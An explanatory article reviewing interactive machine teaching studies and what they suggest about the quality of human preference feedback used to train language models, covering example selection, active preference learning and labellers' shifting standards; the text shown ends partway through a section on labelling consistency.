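# What interactive machine teaching research reveals about the quality of human feedback

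## What is interactive machine teaching, and how does it resemble human feedback for language models?

In interactive machine teaching, a person builds a machine learning model by acting as its teacher. The teacher chooses examples, labels them, explains what matters about them, looks at what the model has learned and decides what to show it next. This is part of a wider field, interactive machine learning, which covers any training in fast cycles where a person gives input, sees the updated model and responds. Researchers in both areas call the model being trained the learner, and they have mostly worked with small models that sort images, documents or gestures into a few categories.

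Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also depend on human judgment. They first learn to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then train them further, partly using people's judgments of their answers. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to earn high scores from a second model, the reward model, which developers have fitted to human judgments. Most of those judgments come from annotators, people who label, rate or compare items, usually for pay. Someone else usually chooses the items.

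Researchers can record every label a person gives a small model and every version of the model that results, which is much harder with a language model trained on answers from many strangers. Experiments on small models are therefore useful for finding errors in human feedback, provided the errors have the same causes in both settings.

### Paint, view, correct

*A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) presented Crayons, a program for designers who wanted a computer to respond to what a camera sees but knew nothing about image processing. To track hands, for example, a designer loads some photographs, defines two "crayons" called Skin and Background, and paints a few strokes of each over the first picture. The program trains a classifier using every painted pixel as a labelled example, then shows its predictions for all the other pixels as a transparent layer over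 the photograph. In the paper's example, the first classifier labelled too much of the hand as background, so the user painted more skin where it had failed. The next classifier found most of the hand but also labelled some of the background as skin, which the user corrected with another round of strokes.

Fails and Olsen wanted a new classifier within one to three seconds, from as many as 200,000 painted pixels with 150 measurements each. To train it that quickly, they chose decision trees, which sort examples through a series of yes-or-no questions, and searched only the middle fifth of each measurement's values for a place to split. The resulting classifier learned less well from a given set of pixels, but Fails and Olsen accepted this because the designer could see the mistakes and paint over them. They needed the classifier only to reflect quickly what she had already shown it, not to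 predict what she would want in new situations.

To test the tool, they gave five briefly trained people four tasks and timed how long each took to reach 98% agreement with pictures that the researchers had labelled by hand, pixel by pixel. Finding skin took 5 minutes 20 seconds on average and 7 minutes at most. Finding the spot of a laser pointer took 39 seconds on average. They compare these times with days to months of hand programming, but that estimate comes from their own experience, not a timed control group, and they acknowledge that five users are too few for statistics. People who painted a little, looked at the result and painted again finished sooner than people who painted many pixels before looking. Four of the five said they had mainly watched for what the classifier was getting right and wrong.

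A companion paper from the same year, *Interactive machine learning* (2003), compared two training algorithms inside this loop. Sporring (2026), in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, reports that ten users needed an average of three to four minutes to reach 97.5% agreement on skin with the algorithm that generalised better, and more than ten minutes with the one that fitted faster. There were no significance tests, but the gap was about threefold whichever algorithm users tried first. A slightly longer wait for a better model can apparently shorten the whole job, so the loop depends on more than speed.

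*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) credits Fails and Olsen with introducing the term "interactive machine learning" to researchers in human-computer interaction. It characterises the approach by its model updates, which are rapid (they immediately follow the person's input), focused (they affect one aspect of the model) and incremental (no single update changes the model drastically). It contrasts this with a project in which machine learning practitioners grouped protein structures, met with biochemists to hear what was wrong, then adjusted the parameters and produced new groupings for the next meeting.

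The tight cycle also changes the person. Amershi and colleagues describe students who used a program called Wekinator to build musical instruments that respond to gestures. The students learned to give clearer examples, and some changed their goals to fit what the model could learn. The finished model therefore partly reflects how the person adapted to it, which is why Amershi and colleagues argue that researchers cannot properly study the system apart from its user.

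The benefit of watching the model change is less settled than the Crayons timings suggest. Sporring reviews later tools that let biologists mark up microscope images and other scans. For one of them, RootPainter, two of its developers spent equal time correcting the model's mistakes and labelling images densely without such corrections. Measurements from the resulting models matched held-out data with an R² (a measure of fit, where 1 is perfect) of 0.80 and 0.75 respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. The results for another tool, Cellpose 2.0, look far better. A single annotator who corrected a pretrained model as it learned drew 167 objects by hand where labelling offline took 663, and 158 against 897 for a second type of image. But the pretrained model and the corrections both contributed to that saving, and the comparison doesn't measure time.

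### What the teacher adds

A Crayons user mostly reacts to errors. In *Machine Teaching* (2017), Simard, Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft Research wanted to give the person a larger role. They argued that the field had focused on better learning algorithms and neglected the people who instruct them. They defined a teacher as someone who transfers knowledge of a concept to a learning machine, with labels as only one way to do so. The teacher can also select revealing examples, state how categories relate (tennis is a sport), point out features that matter, and break a hard concept into simpler ones.

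Simard and colleagues describe the process as a loop. The teacher searches a large pool of unlabelled documents for one that the current model gets wrong, labels it and adds it to the training set. The teacher keeps searching as long as the model can fit all its training examples. When it can't, the teacher looks for the cause, which may be a wrong label or a distinction that the model has no feature to express, and fixes it. Simard and colleagues expect teachers to make mistakes at each of these steps and call these mistakes teaching "bugs". Their paper proposes a research programme and contains no experiment on how often such bugs occur.

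In *Using Expert Patterns in Assisted Interactive Machine Learning*, Wall, Ghorashi and Ramos (2019) give the example of someone who wants a classifier for sports news. She might search for articles that mention Lionel Messi, label them, and check whether the retrained model's predictions agree. She might then define "soccer" as a feature by listing the word, and check again. Six experienced teachers they observed averaged 69 labels and seven such features in 35 minutes. These teachers had no answer key like the reference that researchers had prepared for Crayons users in the experiment, so they had to judge the model by reading a sample of its predictions.

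Ramos, Meek and colleagues gave the approach its current name in *Interactive machine teaching* (2020) and described it as an iterative process in which the human acts as a teacher. In *Evaluating how interactive visualizations can assist in finding samples where and how* (2023), Song, Ramos and Bodik say the teacher plans and updates a curriculum, explains knowledge of the subject, and reviews the learner's progress. They call interactive machine teaching an "opinionated perspective" on interactive machine learning. That seems right, since the two use much the same techniques but differ in what the designer expects of the person.

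These approaches can also be distinguished by who is in control. In *Human-in-the-loop machine learning*, Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues (2023) describe active learning as controlled by the system, which chooses the items a person labels, and machine teaching as controlled by human experts. In interactive machine learning, people and the system interact more closely. Real tools often mix these approaches. For example, a program may choose which image to show while the person chooses where on it to paint. Sporring suggests asking who makes each choice instead of classifying whole systems.

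The phrase "machine teaching" has a second meaning. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses it for the mathematical problem of finding the best (usually the smallest) set of training examples that leads a given learning algorithm to a given target model. The teacher already knows the target and only has to convey it to the learner. To do this, the teacher must also know how the learner learns, as one of the paper's cases shows. The target is the line y = 2x, and the teacher may give only one example, at x = 1. If the learner uses ordinary least squares, the true value, y = 2, is enough. If it uses ridge regression, which pulls estimates towards zero, its estimate of the slope from one example is xy/(x² + λ), where λ sets the strength of the pull. With λ = 1, the true value gives the wrong slope, 1, and the teacher has to supply y = 4 to get a slope of 2.

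No ordinary person would give that label. It requires knowledge of algorithms, which Simard and colleagues don't want people to need. Wall and colleagues therefore say that the mathematical version addresses a different problem from theirs. The mathematical version is still useful because the teaching dimension, which is the size of the smallest sufficient set of examples, shows how far real teachers fall short of the best possible choice.

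### From a human choice to a trained language model

Preference training begins with prompts like the questions and requests users might send. The language model generates two or more responses to each prompt, and an annotator decides which is better. This decision is called a preference comparison. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, describes two early and influential versions from 2022. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. This format produces data quickly, since a ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. But the pairs from one ranking are closely related, so OpenAI kept them together during training to prevent the model from overfitting to them. Anthropic's annotators chose between two responses shown side by side.

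The next step turns these choices into scores. The reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, r. Developers usually link the numbers to the choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If response A scores 1.5 and response B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The reward model in effect predicts that A will win about 73 of 100 comparisons with B. Only the difference matters, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88.

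Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made more probable under the formula, with larger adjustments for more surprising choices. In the example, if the annotator picks A, as predicted, the push to widen the gap between the scores is proportional to 0.27 (1 − 0.73). If the annotator picks B, the push to narrow the gap is proportional to 0.73, nearly three times as strong. The stronger push helps when the scores are wrong, but an annotator's slip on a fairly clear case has the same effect.

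In the last step, the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty that limits how far the model moves from its starting point. Some instead use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the same kind of human comparisons, without a reward model.

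Fails and Olsen could accept a learner that generalised poorly because the user was there to see each mistake and paint over it. A reward model, by contrast, is meant to generalise to responses that no annotator has read, and when it scores one wrongly, there is usually nobody there to notice.

### Where people still enter the process

In 2026, human judgment enters the training of language models in several ways besides preference comparisons. Users rate answers with a thumb up or down. Specialists write rubrics, which list the criteria a good answer to a given task should meet, and another AI model often applies them. Developers write specifications of how the model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. When AI graders make most of the judgments, people check a sample of the grades. In mathematics and programming, training relies heavily on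 automatic tests, and people contribute by deciding what the tests should accept.

Some of these jobs are closer to teaching than others. Someone who writes a rubric does several things that Simard and colleagues ask of a teacher. She breaks "a good answer" into parts, says what matters about each, and can revise the list after seeing how the model performs. An annotator who compares responses can do much less of this. Shi examines three interfaces for collecting feedback on language models. People rank a list in one, choose between two texts in another, and inspect separate claims in the third, but in all three the training algorithm receives only a choice between two responses, without the annotator's reasons.

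The annotator more closely resembles the hired labeller in the practice that machine teaching set out to replace. Simard and colleagues describe how a product team typically built a classifier. The owner of the problem wrote labelling guidelines, sent perhaps 50,000 examples to hired labellers, reviewed the labels, discovered that the guidelines were wrong or the examples unsuitable, and started again. One round took weeks. A project to collect preference data works in much the same way, with prompts and responses in place of examples.

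| | Interactive machine teaching | Preference comparisons for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the items? | The teacher, sometimes with suggestions from the system | Usually the developer chooses the prompts and the model generates the responses |
| Does the person see the model change? | Yes, within seconds in Crayons | Usually not; training happens later and elsewhere |
| Does one person define the target, or do many? | Usually one, whose own idea of the category is the target | Many annotators, working to guidelines that someone else wrote |
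| Can the person check the answer? | Usually, by looking at the picture or reading the document | For a short factual answer, often; for a long proof, program or report, often not in the time available |

Which rows matter most depends on the kind of error. A person's standard can shift halfway through a pile of documents without an interactive loop, and an annotator with a pile of responses is in much the same position. Most annotators don't choose examples, so for errors in that choice, the people to compare with teachers are those who select prompts and write rubrics. Findings about how people react to a learner's progress have little direct bearing on annotators who never see any. Those findings may apply better to users, who talk to the finished model at length, though a thumbs-down today does not visibly change the answer they get tomorrow.

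### Four things that "good feedback" can mean

Accuracy is the most familiar aspect of feedback quality. A judgment is accurate if it matches the right answer, so there has to be one. In the Crayons experiment, hand-labelled pictures supplied a right answer for every pixel. Some comparisons of language model responses also have a right answer, for example when only one of two solutions to an equation is correct. A comparison of two condolence letters doesn't, so researchers have to rely on the opinion of experts or of a majority.

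Consistency means that the same item receives the same judgment again, either from the same person on another day (test-retest consistency) or from a different person. It is easier to measure than accuracy because it needs no answer key, but consistent judgments can still be wrong. Inconsistency within one person and disagreement between people also call for different remedies. Suppose A beats B in 73 comparisons out of 100. Every annotator might waver and pick A about three times in four, or 73 annotators might firmly prefer A while 27 just as firmly prefer B. The Bradley-Terry formula fits the same difference in scores to both cases, although more careful annotators might fix the first and could not change the second.

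Informativeness concerns what the learner gains from feedback. A Crayons user who carefully paints pixels that the classifier already labels correctly gives accurate, consistent labels but teaches it very little. Likewise, when the reward model already gives response A a 99% chance of winning, an annotator who picks A hardly changes the model. Surprising feedback is not always informative, since a person who decides by tossing a coin is unpredictable but conveys nothing about the responses. Sporring also distinguishes feedback that carries information about the target from feedback that improves the learner's predictions. Improvement depends on what the training algorithm can do with the information. A count of labels measures neither the information nor the improvement, and it does not measure the person's effort either, since some labels take far longer to give than others.

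Validity is whether a judgment measures what developers take it to measure. An annotator who always prefers the longer response is perfectly consistent. If longer responses in the batch happen to be better, she will also score well on accuracy, and a reward model will learn her rule from a modest number of comparisons. Her choices reflect a preference for length, but the developer treats them as evidence of helpfulness. This problem barely arises with Crayons, where a person who paints a pixel as skin means that it shows skin. For language models, "Response A is better" can mean that A is more correct, better written, more polite or closer to what the annotator already believed, and the stored comparison looks the same in each case.

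## Which examples do people choose when they teach?

Good examples can let a learner do without most of the training data it would otherwise need, but if the teacher chooses badly, adding more examples can fail to help. To measure how well people choose, researchers need a concept simple enough that they can work out the best examples in advance. They usually use a point on a line that separates two categories.

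### Two examples or fourteen

Suh, Zhu and Amershi (2016), in *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training*, turned the line into a range of car prices from $10,000 to $30,000. A buyer who has $19,000 must teach a robot assistant her limit, but she can only tell it whether a given price is acceptable. The robot starts with the information that there is a single limit, but not where it is.

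Two examples, $19,000 as acceptable and $19,001 as unacceptable, identify the buyer's limit, because only one limit in whole dollars fits both. They are therefore a teaching set. No single example would be enough, so the teaching dimension here is 2. It would still be 2 if the buyer counted in cents.

In active learning, the robot picks the prices and the buyer only answers. The robot does best by asking about the middle of the range still in doubt. If $20,000 is unacceptable, the limit must be lower, so the robot asks about $15,000 next, and each answer halves the range. Locating the limit to within a fraction ε of the full range takes about log₂(1/ε) queries. For one dollar in 20,000, that is about 14, which is how many the robot needed. Counting in cents would add six or seven more. Random sampling requires far more examples, because the number grows in proportion to 1/ε.

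The buyer has the advantage because she already knows the concept, while the robot has to search for it. No active learner can identify a concept from fewer examples than an ideal teacher needs, because any list of queries and answers that identifies the concept is itself a teaching set, and the teacher can use the smallest one.

The search takes longest when the category is small. In a second version of the task, prices run from $500 to $1,500 and the buyer accepts only those from $1,260 to $1,360. The buyer can teach this range with four examples, one on either side of each limit. The robot needed 26 queries. It used 14 of them to find one acceptable price, because until then it could only try prices spread across the whole range. If the buyer starts by giving one acceptable price, the robot can skip those 14 queries.

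But a teacher can also do arbitrarily worse than the robot. Suppose the buyer with a $19,000 limit lists only prices she would accept, such as $19,000, $15,000 and $12,000. Each label is correct, but the examples fit a limit of $25,000 as well as one of $19,000. However many acceptable prices she adds, she will never rule out the higher limits. The robot always finishes because each query rules out about half of the remaining limits.

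Suh and colleagues therefore proposed letting the person start with as many examples as the teaching dimension, after which the robot asks about whatever is still in doubt. An ideal teacher of the single limit finishes in 2 examples, and even the least helpful one finishes in 16.

### Where people begin

Five years earlier, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, had watched 31 people teach a humanlike robot which objects it could pick up with one hand. Each participant first arranged photographs of everyday objects along a ruler from least to most graspable, with a building fixed at one end and a toothbrush at the other, then wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each card. This showed the researchers how each participant ordered the objects and where they divided the two categories. To teach, participants held up cards of their choice and named the category,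 using as few cards as they felt necessary. The robot followed movement with its gaze but learned nothing, so participants received no useful feedback.

An ideal teacher would have shown only the two objects on either side of her own boundary. None of the 31 people began at or near it. Twenty began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with something else, and they used about eight cards on average. Fourteen started with clear cases from both categories and worked towards the boundary, while another fourteen mostly moved along the line from one end towards the other. The remaining three, who showed only graspable objects, were all in the group of 16 who could explain their choices in their own words. Khan and colleagues suspect that these three felt they had already stated the rule, which is plausible, though three people provide little evidence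 for it.

When asked why they had not started near the boundary, most participants said they wanted to begin with clear examples. Khan and colleagues argue that this is rational if the learner might attend to many features. A toothbrush and a building differ in graspability, but also in colour, age and price, and a learner that sees only these two examples cannot tell which difference matters.

Their model puts graspability on a scale from 0 to 1, with the boundary at 0.5. The learner considers rules that each use one feature and one cut-off, and picks at random from those that fit the examples so far. If the teacher shows two objects just either side of the boundary, only a tiny range of graspability cut-offs fits. But the objects also differ by chance on each irrelevant feature, such as colour, by a third of the scale on average, and every cut-off in that gap fits too. The learner will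 almost certainly pick a rule about an irrelevant feature, which is right half the time. If the teacher shows two extreme objects instead, a wide range of graspability cut-offs fits. Many of these are inaccurate, but on average they do better than a rule about an irrelevant feature.

If c is the total width of the gaps on the irrelevant features, the best position for the graspable object is

a = (√(c² + 2c) − c + 1) / 2

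and the best position for the other object is 1 − a. When graspability is the only feature, c is 0 and both objects belong at the boundary. With ten features c averages 3, which puts the graspable object at 0.94, and with 100 features it moves to 0.99. The benefit of the first pair is modest. With c at 3, the formula for the learner's expected error gives 50% for a pair at the boundary and about 44% for the best pair. Clear cases also lose their advantage quickly, since each new example rules out more of the irrelevant features. With ten features, typical best positions for the graspable object in the first three pairs are 0.94, 0.82 and 0.70.

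This shows that starting with clear cases can be sensible, but not that the participants reasoned this way. Khan and colleagues built the model after seeing the data, and it accounts for the fourteen people who worked inwards from both ends but not for the other seventeen. The model also predicts that people will start at the boundary when only the relevant feature varies, but the researchers left testing this for later work.

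The car task comes close to testing this, because price was the only feature and participants knew what kind of rule the robot had to learn. Of 38 people who taught the single limit by themselves, 20 opened with the two boundary prices. Of 37 who taught the range, 15 opened with the four prices needed. Both shares are well above the zero of 31 in the grasping task, but exact prices are also easier to place than vague judgments about what a robot can grasp.

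### Stopping too early

Suh and colleagues recruited 481 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly decided who would choose the prices. The instructions asked for the fewest examples that would still make the limit or range clear. Before analysing how many examples people used, the researchers removed 59 participants who had given any wrong label, so the people in the table who failed did so only because of the examples they chose. None of the participants had received training in how to teach.

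| | Single limit | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient set | 2 | 4 |
| Examples needed when the robot chose every price | 14 | 26 |
| Average when the person started and the robot finished | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Self-directed teachers who gave exactly the smallest set | 31.6% | 32.4% |
| Self-directed teachers who gave more than they needed to | 29.0% | 8.1% |
| Self-directed teachers who stopped too early | 39.5% | 59.5% |

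The request for few examples may have encouraged some people to stop early, but keeping the number low was also part of the task. Their comments suggest that misunderstanding the learner was another cause. Some people teaching a single limit thought the robot was looking for a range, so they entered the lowest and highest acceptable prices. Others gave the four prices that define the range and then added one from the middle, as if the robot also needed a typical case. One person in a pilot entered every acceptable price. Misunderstanding the learner can therefore lead people to give too many examples or too few.

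The experiment also shows that who chooses an item can affect the label. People gave the wrong label for 2.2% of the prices they had entered themselves and 4% of those the robot had asked about. On the range task, they labelled 17.3 prices a minute when the robot chose and 2.8 when they chose for themselves. Suh and colleagues suspect that people pay less attention to items someone else has picked. Another possible reason is that the robot's queries close in on the boundary, where it is easy to misread $19,002 as an acceptable price. The error rates alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

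Teaching with good examples took 4 labels instead of 26, but it saved hardly any time because thinking of a good example took longer than judging one. Sessions on the range task lasted 56.5 seconds when people chose the prices and 63 seconds when they answered queries.

### Near misses and variety

For most concepts, a teacher can't place her examples along a single line. Cakmak and Thomaz (2010) used pairs of coloured paper shapes in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*. A "house" was any pair with a pink triangle above a square. The size of either piece and the colour of the square made no difference, so only three of the six features mattered.

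Five examples are enough to teach this concept. The teacher shows one house, then another that differs in all three irrelevant features, which proves that none of them matters. She then shows three near misses, each of which breaks just one requirement, so the learner can tell why it isn't a house. If the top piece had both the wrong colour and the wrong shape, the learner couldn't tell which of them ruled the example out.

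Of 24 people who taught a robot without advice, six gave enough examples to identify the concept, and they needed about 11 on average. Ten stopped while the robot would still have misclassified some pairs. People were better at showing what belonged to the category than at showing where it ended. Twenty-two began with a house, and most of the houses people showed gave the robot new information, though only two people ever changed all three irrelevant features at once. Only about a third of the examples that were not houses were as informative as they could have been.

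In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2020), which used photographs rather than paper shapes, even the positive examples often lacked variety. The study asked 100 crowd workers to train an app on their own phones to tell apart three similar household objects, such as three spice jars. Each person took 30 photographs of each object and could earn a bonus if the app recognised them "anywhere, anytime, for anyone". That calls for photographs that differ in distance, viewpoint, background and lighting. Seventy-seven people varied at least one of these, but only 11 varied all four, and 47 varied the photographs of some objects but not of others. The other 23 people varied none, and five of these said that consistency was important, including one who described the aim as "Keeping the pictures the same."

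Participants then tested the app on 15 new photographs, and 30 of the 100 people varied nothing in them. Someone who photographs a jar on the same kitchen counter in training and testing may get good results and see no reason to change anything. Hong and colleagues offered a larger bonus for a second attempt, but fewer people varied the background. The average F-score, which combines missed and mistaken identifications on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.746 the first time and 0.749 the second. Because participants took their own test photographs, these scores don't measure how well the apps would have worked elsewhere.

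### Can people learn to choose better?

Asking people to teach efficiently does not seem to help. When Cakmak and Thomaz moved the paper shapes to a computer screen, 8 of 20 people gave examples that fully identified their first concept. Ten of the 20 then taught a second concept with the instruction to use as few examples as possible, and only two succeeded. The group's mix of good and bad examples barely changed, and some people apparently just stopped sooner.

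Showing people what a good set of examples looks like works better. Some of the car buyers first read a hint, such as that someone with a limit of $20,000 could have taught it with $20,000 and $20,001. Others, who taught the range, worked through a tutorial with a number line and three short quizzes. Suh and colleagues found more ideal teachers in every group that received help, and the tutorial helped more than the hint. One participant who had read the hint said they just copied the pattern, which works only if the new task has the same form. Many people who gave the right examples still added unnecessary ones.

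Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) also tested such advice in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*. They had 160 people online teach categories of cartoon faces, such as "angry", defined by particular eyebrows and a particular mouth. Half received step-by-step instructions based on the best possible procedure. The other half got no instructions on method but could win extra pay for the best result with the fewest examples. Of the 80 teachers in each group, 41 with instructions and 17 without gave examples that identified the category exactly. After the smallest number of examples that could identify the category, the learner's average accuracy was 82% with instructions and 39% without.

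Even so, only 17 of the guided teachers followed the procedure perfectly, although 57 said they had no problems with it. Those who reported difficulty all mentioned the near misses, where they had to change one relevant feature, change it back and move on to the next. Most people who received such instructions for the paper shapes had also failed at this step.

Cakmak and Thomaz also gave looser advice to another 40 people, telling them to make members of the category as different from one another as possible and non-members as similar to members as possible. This helped less than the full procedure, partly because it included no rule for when to stop. But a teacher can follow it without knowing the best possible set of examples, which nobody knows in most real tasks.

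Wall and colleagues took their advice from experienced teachers instead of from theory. The experts they watched began with keyword searches for clear members of the category and usually added random documents as non-members. They then labeled documents that the model classified with low confidence, and later looked for varied or difficult ones that might "break" it. Like many of the participants with the robot, the experts moved from clear cases towards the boundary. Wall and colleagues turned these habits into on-screen prompts, which a hidden researcher sent at suitable moments to some of the 24 novices who were building a classifier for travel articles.

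After 45 minutes, the guided novices' models had a median F-score of 0.24, compared with 0.22 for the unguided novices and 0.29 for three experts. The two groups of novices did not differ significantly in their scores or in how much effort they reported. All of the models were poor, including the experts', so the session may have been too short for better examples to improve the models. Still, the contrast with the cartoon faces is a reason for caution, because advice has worked best where researchers already knew the ideal examples and a human teacher was least needed.

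### Letting the learner ask

People are good at providing a first clear example but bad at working through near misses one by one, while computers have the opposite strengths. Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, calculate that an active learner with six yes-or-no features may need 10 to 64 queries if it starts with no examples. Once it has one member of the category, it needs at most six, since it can change one feature at a time and ask whether the result still belongs. In their experiment, ten people gave two well-chosen members and then let a simulated robot ask for the rest. All ten fully specified the concept with the fewest possible examples or close to it.

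Constant questions can bother teachers, however. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people each taught a physical robot in four sessions. The robot asked no questions in one session and asked after every example in another. In the other two, it asked only when certain conditions were met, or only when the teacher invited questions. Some participants complained that the constant questions bombarded them or left them with a minor role. Even so, participants rated all the sessions with questions as more enjoyable than the one without. When choosing between the last two versions, two-thirds preferred to invite the questions themselves.

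Practice may explain part of the silent session's low rating, because that session always came first and each session used a different concept. The experiment supports giving teachers some control over queries, but not eliminating queries. An annotator who compares language model responses has no such control, and she usually can't show the model a case she thinks it has missed.

### Who supplies the prompts?

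Someone who selects prompts for training a language model is also choosing examples for a learner, but nobody can tell her which examples would be ideal. "Helpful" has no known boundary like $19,000, so its teaching dimension is unknown too. Researchers can't count how many comparisons are unnecessary or missing, but they can look at which cases people have supplied.

Many of the public prompts come from people who were not trying to teach anything. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their data, traces the prompts in Anthropic's 2022 dataset, published with about 160,000 comparisons, to crowd workers who wrote to the model about any task, question or topic they liked. The survey found no further information on how Anthropic selected prompts in later work.

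Visitors to LMArena, a public website, type a prompt, see answers from two models and vote. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) analyses 135,634 of these votes from April to July 2025. The prompts reflect what visitors happened to want. In earlier data from the same site, then called Chatbot Arena, *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) found a heavy bias towards technical subjects such as computer science. It suggests that this bias helps explain the strong preferences for clarity, accuracy and thoroughness. Votes on other kinds of requests, such as help with a eulogy, might have shown different preferences.

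Other cases are missing for reasons that have nothing to do with skill. The French government runs a similar site, and *compar:IA* (2026) reports that its data contain little about law, healthcare, internal administration or corporate decisions. The site may publish any prompt, so users are often reluctant to submit confidential work. A doctor is right to keep a patient's case off a public website, and training in how to choose examples would not fill this gap. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) likewise finds that most prompts in its catalogue are in English and come from Western platforms, with less coverage of prompts from inside companies. As with a self-directed teacher who stops too early, whole regions have no examples, but this is only an analogy.

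The source of the prompts also affects what we can learn from comparing datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) filtered three preference datasets for claims and kept 41,787 examples. Factual questions dominated in Anthropic's data, while the Community Alignment dataset had relatively more questions about morals, relationships and how users see themselves. If reward models trained on these two datasets disagree, it may be because the annotators answered different questions rather than because they hold different values.

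Some projects do choose their prompts deliberately, which makes them a closer parallel with teaching. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset that several teams compiled. Theological and religious issues account for 42.1% of the prompts, followed by political and social issues with 16.1%. The project started from a normative framework, so the teams may have intended some of this imbalance. The project later left 303 prompts out of its preference data because annotators had supplied alternative responses without explicitly marking them as unacceptable. This rule drops pairs in which both responses might be acceptable, so the removed prompts may be the ones closest to the boundary, which unaided teachers also tend to neglect.

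Developers can try to improve coverage by planning it, as in *TaP* (2025), where language models write prompts to fill a taxonomy, a branching list of subjects. GPT-4 wrote 27,715 prompts and DeepSeek-V2 wrote 50,929, but both spread them across 12 disciplines in very similar proportions, so the list evidently affected coverage more than the choice of model did. Whoever writes the list is therefore the real teacher, and can ensure that medicine gets its share of prompts. But a full category may still contain only easy cases, just as a teacher can show many kinds of houses and no near misses.

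Feedback depends on the responses as well as the prompts, because annotators can choose only between the responses they are shown. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compared texts generated by models with texts written by people. The models mostly reproduced the more typical human responses and missed more of the unusual ones than a separate sample of human writers did. Annotators who see only responses from such models may never get the chance to prefer an unusual answer, even with a carefully chosen prompt. This last point is an inference, because the study didn't measure annotators' preferences.

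### When an algorithm chooses the comparisons

Active learning is a natural way to choose which responses to compare. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this choice as an experimental design problem of deciding which pairs to send to which annotators on a limited budget. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the information an annotator's answer provides about the difference between two responses' scores is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the first response wins. This is 0.25 for an even match, about 0.20 when the scores differ by 1, and 0.01 when one response has a 99% chance of winning.

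*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) therefore treats near ties as the most informative pairs, for the same reason that the robot asks about the middle of the remaining price range. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) instead recommends pairs with moderate differences in score, spread widely over the kinds of response the model can produce. One reason for the spread is that two responses can tie simply because they are almost identical, and a choice between them reveals very little about what people value. In tests with several open models and datasets, this approach performed well against other ways of selecting pairs, and it did better still when a pair could contain responses to different prompts.

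Research on data collection supports the same conclusion. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that its adaptive method of pairing items gets more information from each judgment when the budget is small. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) applies the idea in a complete pipeline, which updates its estimates of response quality as labels arrive and uses them to pick the next pair. Choosing pairs algorithmically can evidently reduce the number of labels a reward model needs.

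The calculation assumes that people follow the Bradley-Terry formula equally well on every pair, but near ties may produce worse labels if their difficulty tempts annotators to stop thinking. Suppose an annotator gives near ties her full attention only half the time and answers at random otherwise. The information in each answer then drops from 0.25 to about 0.06. A clearer pair, with scores that differ by 2, yields about 0.10 if she judges it carefully, which makes it the better choice. These rates are invented, but they show that inattention on near ties can reverse the ranking.

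Hard cases are common. In the LMArena data, visitors declared a tie or rejected both responses in 27.5% of votes, and an algorithm that looks for near ties would presumably send annotators more pairs of this kind. The car buyers made nearly twice as many errors on prices the robot had picked, but that ratio may not hold for essays, because getting a number wrong is different from being unsure which of two essays is better. A direct test would give the same annotators a shuffled mix of pairs chosen by an algorithm and pairs drawn at random, without telling them which was which. It would repeat some of each kind after a few days, then compare the two kinds on how often annotators changed their answers and how long they took.

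## Does a person's standard stay the same while they label?

People change some of their answers when they see an item again, even if the item and the question haven't changed. Sometimes this is because they worked out what they were looking for only after they started. Suppose someone is labelling web pages as "travel" or "not travel". She accepts a commuter timetable, since it helps people get from one place to another. Eighty pages later, after several car adverts and a report on airline shares, she decides that travel means trips taken for pleasure. The timetable label is now wrong by her own standard, although she gave it carefully.

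A labeller's own idea of a category can change while she labels, which can leave her with inconsistent labels. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) calls this change concept evolution.

Changes in the data are a different problem from concept evolution. A spam filter may get worse because spammers have changed their wording, while its owner still means the same thing by "spam". Her old labels are still right for the old emails, so she only needs to label some new ones. If her idea of spam changes, she would label some of the old emails differently, and labeling new ones doesn't correct the labels she has already given.

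### The same 200 pages, four weeks later

The simplest way to test whether a person's standard has changed is to have them label the same items again. Kulesza and colleagues had nine machine learning experts label the same 200 web pages in two sessions, four weeks apart. *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) reports that the experts agreed with their own earlier labels on 81.7% of the pages on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. That is about 37 changed labels per person.

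One possible explanation is that each expert had a fixed standard and sometimes slipped. If the chance of a slip is e, the two labels agree when both are right or both are slips:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

An agreement of 0.817 gives an e of about 0.10, so roughly one label in ten would be wrong in each session.

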